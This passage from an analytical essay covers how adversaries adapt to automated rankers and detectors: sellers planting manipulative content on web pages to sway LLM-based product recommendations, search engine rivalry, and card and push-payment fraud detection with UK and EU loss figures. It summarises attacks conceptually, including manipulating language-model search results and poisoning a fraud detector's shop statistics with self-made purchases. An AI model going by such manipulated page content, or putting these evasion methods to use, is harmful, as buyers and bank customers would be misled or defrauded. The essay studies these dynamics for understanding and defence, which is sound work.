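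The researchers next had four products compete and varied how many of their pages used manipulation. Each seller was better off manipulating than staying honest, whatever the others did. But when manipulation spread, the system recommended all the products less often than when everyone was honest. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The exposure game was also a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of exposure was low.

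Part of the loss came from how the models reacted. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several manipulated pages. Sellers lose when this happens. Buyers get no advice, but they also avoid a rigged recommendation, so the sellers' losses don't measure the harm to buyers.

In most of these experiments, the systems were told to search the researchers' own website. Those experiments show what can happen once a model reads manipulated pages, but not how often such pages would appear in an ordinary search. The systems were also from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

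Sellers who compete repeatedly could in principle restrain one another. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation as an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and finds that limiting the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to try them. This may be partly because attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $5 and success is worth $1,000, trying is profitable on average even with a 1 per cent chance of success. The paper suggests that search engines could make repeated manipulation increasingly expensive and reward sellers for long-term good behaviour.

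### Competition between search engines

In all these contests, authors compete under the same ranking. Rivalry between search engines could have the opposite effect, because an engine that shows less spam might win users from the others. Like customers leaving a bad seller, users would have to recognise poor results and have a better engine to switch to.

Both conditions are doubtful. Bevendorff and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary German users were largely unaware of search engine optimization and less knowledgeable users tended to trust Google more. They also found DuckDuckGo's results extremely similar to Bing's, so the three engines offered little more than two different rankings. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. This market therefore provides little evidence of what stronger competition could do.

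Even an improvement at one engine is hard to attribute to rivalry. Bing may have reduced affiliate spam in 2023 to compete with Google, but Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that Bing may instead have benefited by luck when some spam sites disappeared after Google's updates. Spammers who get most of their visitors from Google may give up when Google demotes them, which would reduce spam on smaller engines that had changed nothing.

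Theoretical work has tended to study one kind of rivalry at a time. Ben Basat and colleagues mention a model by Izsak and colleagues (2014) in which two search engines compete but the documents never change. In Ben Basat and colleagues' own model, document authors compete, but there is only one engine and its ranking formula stays fixed.

Combining the two could make the repair harder. In the example with topics A and B, the adjusted ranking improves results only after authors respond to it. Until then, it sometimes shows readers a mixed page when a better page about A is available. A rival engine that always put the most relevant page first would give better results in the meantime and might attract those readers. Authors would then have less reason to write about B, and might never make the change the adjusted ranking was meant to encourage.

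## Fraud detection: how detectors and fraudsters adapt to each other

A card-issuing bank has to decide within seconds whether each payment is genuine. Like a search engine, it relies on software that people try to fool, but it can measure its mistakes in money, because each missed fraud costs somebody a known amount. The corrective hypothesis predicts that such losses drive out bad measures, so if it holds anywhere, it should hold in fraud detection.

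### How a detector scores a payment

A fraud detector uses the *features* of a payment. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount or the merchant's country. Others summarize the history of the card or payment terminal, such as how much the customer usually spends in a week. A program trained on past payments turns these features into a score that estimates how likely fraud is. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or passes it to an investigator. Most banks also apply some rules written by hand.

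According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, investigators then review the alerts, call cardholders and label each payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and the labels go back into the system. The bank immediately blocks any card it suspects. But investigators can check only a few payments, so most labels depend on customers, who may not notice a fraudulent payment until days or weeks later.

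The bank wants to stop fraud without obstructing honest customers. As a proxy, its detector measures how closely a payment resembles frauds that somebody noticed in the past. If most of those were large night-time purchases of electronics, a thief who uses a stolen card to buy groceries at noon may get a low score. Unreported frauds make the proxy worse because they stay in the training data labeled as honest payments.

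### Why false alarms outnumber frauds

Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of frauds while flagging 1 per cent of honest payments. Among 100,000 payments, it catches 90 of the 100 frauds and flags 999 honest payments, or about 11 false alarms for each fraud caught.

If fraudsters change their methods so that the detector catches only 50 per cent of frauds, it still flags 999 honest payments, and the number of false alarms for each fraud caught rises to about 20. Investigators do nearly as much work as before but find little more than half as much fraud. The bank could lower the threshold until the detector catches 90 frauds again, but if that meant flagging 3 per cent of honest payments, there would be about 33 false alarms for each fraud caught.

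Real frauds are rarer still. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, published by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts about 17 million fraudulent payments among the 111 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or about 1 in 6,500. At that rate, a detector with a 90 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 72 false alarms for each fraud it caught. The rate of attempted fraud is higher, because the count leaves out frauds that banks stopped. Even so, a bank can't reasonably flag anywhere near 1 per cent of honest payments. It has to set a high threshold, which leaves fraudsters many ways to stay below it.

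### Retraining on late and missing labels

The obvious defence is to retrain the detector on recent payments. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied more than 75 million card transactions over three years and showed that *concept drift* affects detection. Concept drift is a change in the patterns a program has learned, which happens here because customers develop new habits and fraudsters adopt new strategies.

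Retraining a detector too early can teach it to accept a new kind of fraud. Suppose a new scheme produces 100 fraudulent payments a day that the detector misses, and customers report each one ten days later. A bank that retrains after seven days and treats unreported payments as honest will train the detector on 700 fraudulent payments labeled as honest. If it waits another ten days, it will have the right labels for those 700, but 1,000 more fraudulent payments will have gone through.

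Labels from investigators arrive sooner, but they cover only payments that the detector has already flagged. In a related paper, Dal Pozzolo and his co-authors got the best results by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combining their outputs. This substantially increased the share of alerts that were real frauds.

Blocking payments can also hide a detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly treats a new airline as risky and the bank declines every payment to it without asking the customers, nobody learns that the payments were honest, so retraining may never correct the mistake. The bank could check by letting through a random sample of suspicious payments. In the example with 11 false alarms for each fraud, about 8 per cent of flagged payments are fraudulent, so letting through 100 payments of £100 each would cost around £830.

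Fraudsters can also deliberately supply misleading examples. Suppose a detector judges online shops by the share of their payments that customers report as fraud, and one shop has 10 reports in 200 payments, or 5 per cent. A fraudster who controls the shop could make 800 small purchases there with their own cards, reducing the share to 1 per cent. They would get the money back, less the card fees.

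A milder version of this targets one customer at a time. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. As the amounts rise, the victim's payment history makes later payments harder to recognise as fraud.

### Simulated fraudsters

Zeager and colleagues (2017) tested whether they could prepare a fraud detector for fraudsters' next strategy. Their detector used logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent transactions past the detector, assumed that fraudsters would use it next, and retrained the detector to counter it. The project aimed to account for what fraudsters know about the detector, according to the UVA School of Data Science, where the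 students leading it were based.

Over several rounds, the adapting detector's AUC rose relative to a static detector's. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. A follow-up study, *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018), also describes the result as an advantage for retrained classifiers over static ones. But the defenders assumed the fraudster's next strategy, much as the designers of the early spam filter did, so the result is little evidence of how retraining would perform against a fraudster who does something else.

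*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models a fraudster that improves its attacks through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The attacker can choose some features of each payment, such as the amount, and can see some others that it can't change. The rest, such as the card's history, may be hidden from it. It has no access to the detector's internal workings or to training data, and after each attempt it learns only whether the payment went through.

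The researchers tested it on simulated card payments, on artificial clusters of data points and on a well-known set of real European transactions from 2013. They attacked two kinds of detector, a neural network and a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the simulated payments, the two detectors caught 81 and 82 per cent of ordinary frauds. But when the attacker could neither see nor control the card and terminal histories, it got 97 per cent of 4,000 attempts past the neural network and only 28 per cent past the random forest.

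A bank comparing these detectors on past fraud would have seen almost no difference between them. Accuracy on old data was a poor proxy here for resistance to new attacks. The random forest was vulnerable too. When the attacker could also shape the terminal's history, its success rate against the forest was 32 per cent over the first 300 attempts and 74 per cent over all 4,000.

In practice, those early failures would use up many cards. At a 32 per cent success rate, about 204 of the first 300 attempts fail, and a bank would normally block the card after each failure. The experiment also gave the attacker immediate feedback and unlimited attempts, and never retrained the detector. On the other hand, the researchers trained the detectors on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments. A bank that must avoid false alarms among millions of honest customers would have to let more of the suspicious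 payments through. Lunghi and colleagues say their method is not ready for use against a real system.

Detectors can train against simulated attacks too. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* comes from the research arm of Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. It reports that such training prevents a performance drop of about 30 per cent under moderate attack and lowers performance by less than 7 per cent when there is no attack. If both percentages measure the same thing, the training improves average performance when attacks are under way more than about a fifth of the time. However, Feedzai was testing its own method, and the Go experiments raise the question of how well the retrained detector would handle an attack it had not been trained on.

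### From counterfeit cards to remote purchases

Criminals used to make counterfeit cards by copying the data on the magnetic stripe. Chip cards made this much harder, because the chip produces a new code for each payment. UK Finance credits chips with the decline in counterfeit fraud since 2008. But a thief needs only the card's details to buy something online, so chips offer no protection there.

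The table shows fraud on British cards over the past decade.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| Average loss per remote case | £300 | £132 |
| Card fraud losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Remote purchases already accounted for 70 per cent of losses in 2016, so most of the move away from counterfeiting had happened by then. After 2016, losses from counterfeiting fell by £32 million and losses from remote purchases fell slightly. Combined losses from lost and stolen cards and identity theft rose by about £27 million. Some fraudsters may have moved to these methods, but the totals can't show whether the same people were involved.

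Whether card fraud fell depends on the measure. Total losses fell by 4 per cent, and by more after inflation. Losses per pound spent fell by about a third, while the number of cases of all kinds more than doubled. (A case is a card or account that lost money, so one person with two cards can count twice.)

One reason for the smaller average loss is the one-time passcode, a number that a bank sends to the customer's phone to confirm a payment. UK Finance says criminals get around this by tricking customers into revealing the code, which they may use to add the stolen card to a digital wallet. The defence therefore reduced what criminals took from each card but did not stop them from attacking more cards.

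Card fraud in Europe is similarly concentrated. In 2024, remote payments made up 28 per cent of card spending but 83 per cent of card fraud by value. The fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA than when it was in the same country. EU rules require *strong customer authentication*, which means confirming a payment in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Merchants elsewhere may not ask for it.

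The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that the requirement works. It probably helps, although payments to distant merchants may be riskier for other reasons. Simple comparisons of fraud rates can also mislead. Fraud was more common among bank transfers with strong authentication than among those without it, probably because banks use it for the riskier transfers.

### From stolen details to tricked customers

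In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money. This defeats many of the checks described so far, because the real customer makes the payment on their usual phone with the correct password, and there is little for a detector designed to spot impostors to find.

| UK losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £784m | £730m | £703m |
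| APP fraud | £421m | £583m | £576m |
| Total | £1,205m | £1,314m | £1,280m |

Unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and APP losses rose by £156 million when measured from 2020, which looks like fraud moving to a weaker point, but both fell slightly when measured from 2021. The UK has no comparable APP figures from before 2020, so it's hard to tell which year was unusual.

The latest figures fit the first reading better. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 APP losses rose by 22 per cent to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent to £343.5 million. UK Finance says that better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards tricking customers. That may be true, but unauthorised losses fell by only about £7 million, while APP losses rose by about £57 million. Unless the criminals who switched stole far more than before, most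 of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

To measure displacement properly, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without the new defence. Suppose one kind of fraud falls from 100 to 40 after a bank improves its checks, while another rises from 50 to 80. The annual totals would be the same whether half of the prevented fraud moved to the second kind or the second kind would have risen to 80 anyway because more people were shopping online.

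There is better evidence of displacement within APP fraud. In *malicious redirection*, the victim means to pay a real payee, such as a solicitor or builder, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can catch some of these payments by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. This check doesn't help when the customer believes that a *malicious payee*, such as a fake seller or bogus investment firm, is genuine. Redirection caused over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, and malicious payees caused the rest. In 2025, losses to malicious payees rose by 35 per cent, or about £113 million, while losses to redirection fell by about £21 million.

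Again, the growth was much larger than the fall. Part of the growth also comes from older frauds, because victims may take years to recognise an investment or romance scam, and UK Finance counts the loss in the year someone confirms the fraud.

In the EEA, losses from fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24 per cent in 2024 to €2.5 billion, and the share that involved manipulating the payer rose from 65 to 74 per cent. By these figures, losses from manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from other transfer fraud fell from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, and that stopping manipulation will need new approaches. Total payment fraud rose by 17 per cent to €4.2 billion, but stayed at about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments.

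Figures for prevented fraud would help to separate better defences from weaker attacks, but they can overstate how much fraud banks prevent. UK Finance says that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Suppose a thief tries to buy a £200 phone, fails five times and then succeeds. If the bank counts every attempt, it has prevented £1,000 of fraud and lost £200, a prevention rate of 83 per cent, even though the thief got the phone. The figures may also include honest payments that banks blocked by mistake.

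Bank statistics also miss frauds that customers never report to their banks. MoneyWeek's *Scammers steal over £600 million from Brits* cites an Office for National Statistics estimate that fraud cases rose by 31 per cent in a year, but losses may not have changed at the same rate.

### When one bank improves its detector

A fraudster who finds one bank difficult can try another. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts to steal £1,000 each time, and always choose the bank that catches fewer attempts. If two banks are equally good at catching fraud, the attempts divide evenly between them.

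| Share caught, bank A | Share caught, bank B | A's losses | B's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 |
| 70% | 60% | £0 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 70% | 70% | £15,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 |

When bank A raises its detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent, it saves £50,000, but total losses fall by only £10,000 because the other £40,000 in losses moves to bank B. Bank B then has a strong reason to improve its own detector. If each attempt costs the fraudsters £250, fraud stops being profitable once both banks catch more than 75 per cent. Competition can therefore correct the measure in this example, provided that the banks bear the losses and can afford the improvements. A small bank that can't keep up would attract fraudsters from the other banks. National totals combine all banks, so they can't show how often fraud moves to weaker banks.

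The example also shows why a bank might not want to share its methods. If A gives its improved detector to B, total losses fall from £40,000 to £30,000, but A's own losses rise from zero to £15,000. B saves £25,000, so it could pay A £20,000 and leave each bank £5,000 better off. A trade body or a vendor that supplies many banks can also help them share better detectors.

Sharing data also helps by filling in missing labels. If a customer of one bank reports that an account belongs to a scammer, other banks can stop payments to it before their own customers lose anything. UK Finance reports that its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million. That is about £5 a record, and less than half a per cent of the £1.28 billion that criminals stole. Its intelligence unit also returned 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that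 issued them, which may have prevented much more fraud.

Shared methods have the drawback of making banks more alike. Lunghi and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker builds a substitute for a bank's detector, possibly using old data or data from another institution, and practises on that. This works only if the patterns in that data are similar enough to the bank's own. If every bank used the same detector, a fraudster who got past it at one bank could get past it at all of them.

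### Who pays for the loss

A bank's incentive to stop fraud depends on how much of the loss it bears. Suppose a payment of value L has probability p of being fraudulent, the bank bears a share s of any fraud loss, and bothering an honest customer costs it c. Blocking the payment is worthwhile for the bank when p·s·L is greater than (1 − p)·c, which gives:

p > c / (c + sL)

For a £2,000 payment with c = £10, a bank that bears the whole loss should block the payment if the chance of fraud is above 0.5 per cent. A bank that bears 15 per cent of the loss should block it only if the chance is above 3.2 per cent, so it would let through a payment with a 2 per cent chance of fraud, even though the expected loss is £40, mostly the customer's. The bank's own losses are therefore a poor proxy for the harm that fraud does.

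The EBA and ECB found that customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38 per cent of losses from card fraud.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the scammer's bank also has a reason to look for fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money covered by the rules in the first 18 months, compared with 61 per cent in 2024. But the 2024 figure comes from UK Finance, whose data also include losses outside the rules. By that broader measure, the rate was 65 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the improvement was much smaller than the PSR's comparison suggests.

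The rule clearly shifted losses from victims to banks, but there is little sign so far that it reduced fraud. APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025 and again in early 2026. They might have risen faster without the rule, and the promise of reimbursement may have encouraged more victims to come forward.

Fraud may also have shifted to payments outside the rule, which covers claims up to £85,000 from individuals, very small businesses and charities. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to a sharp rise in APP fraud through international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. We would expect this if banks guarded most closely the payments for which they are liable, but scammers may have had other reasons to use these routes. Loss figures also leave out the harm to honest customers when banks delay or refuse their payments for fear of having to reimburse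 fraud losses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) reports that the banks want technology and telecoms firms to share the cost, and online marketplaces to verify sellers. By UK Finance's count, 58 per cent of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began online, but these accounted for only 33 per cent of losses. The banks would benefit from this change, but the argument about incentives applies to any company. A platform that earns money from a scammer's advertisement and pays nothing to the victims has less reason to improve its checks.

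### AI on both sides

Official statistics record little about AI. The EBA and ECB classify fraud by whether a criminal issued the payment order, altered it or manipulated the payer, and UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight types of scam. Neither classification distinguishes messages written by a language model from those written by a person, so these figures can't show how much of the recent growth is due to AI.

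Most of the stronger claims come from companies that sell defences. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to personalise scams and to open accounts by getting past identity checks with *deepfakes* (realistic fake images or videos). BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions show a 62 per cent rise in scam attempts in 2025. But the figure counts attempts of every kind, and it would also rise if detectors recognised more of them. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026) cites a Barclays survey in which 78 per cent of British adults said that advances in AI had made scams more convincing. The survey measures people's beliefs about scams, not how many scams used AI.

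The evidence on defence is no better. The vendors recommend AI that looks for unusual patterns in how a customer uses a banking app, even when the password is correct. UK Finance reports that sharing intelligence with a large online platform increased the detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30 per cent. UK Finance doesn't say how many legitimate advertisements the platform flagged, so we can't tell whether the screening became more accurate or merely stricter.

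One of the clearest recent improvements may have had little to do with AI. Losses from remote purchase fraud fell by 10 per cent and cases by 19 per cent in the first half of 2026, after the banking industry ran campaigns warning customers not to share one-time passcodes.
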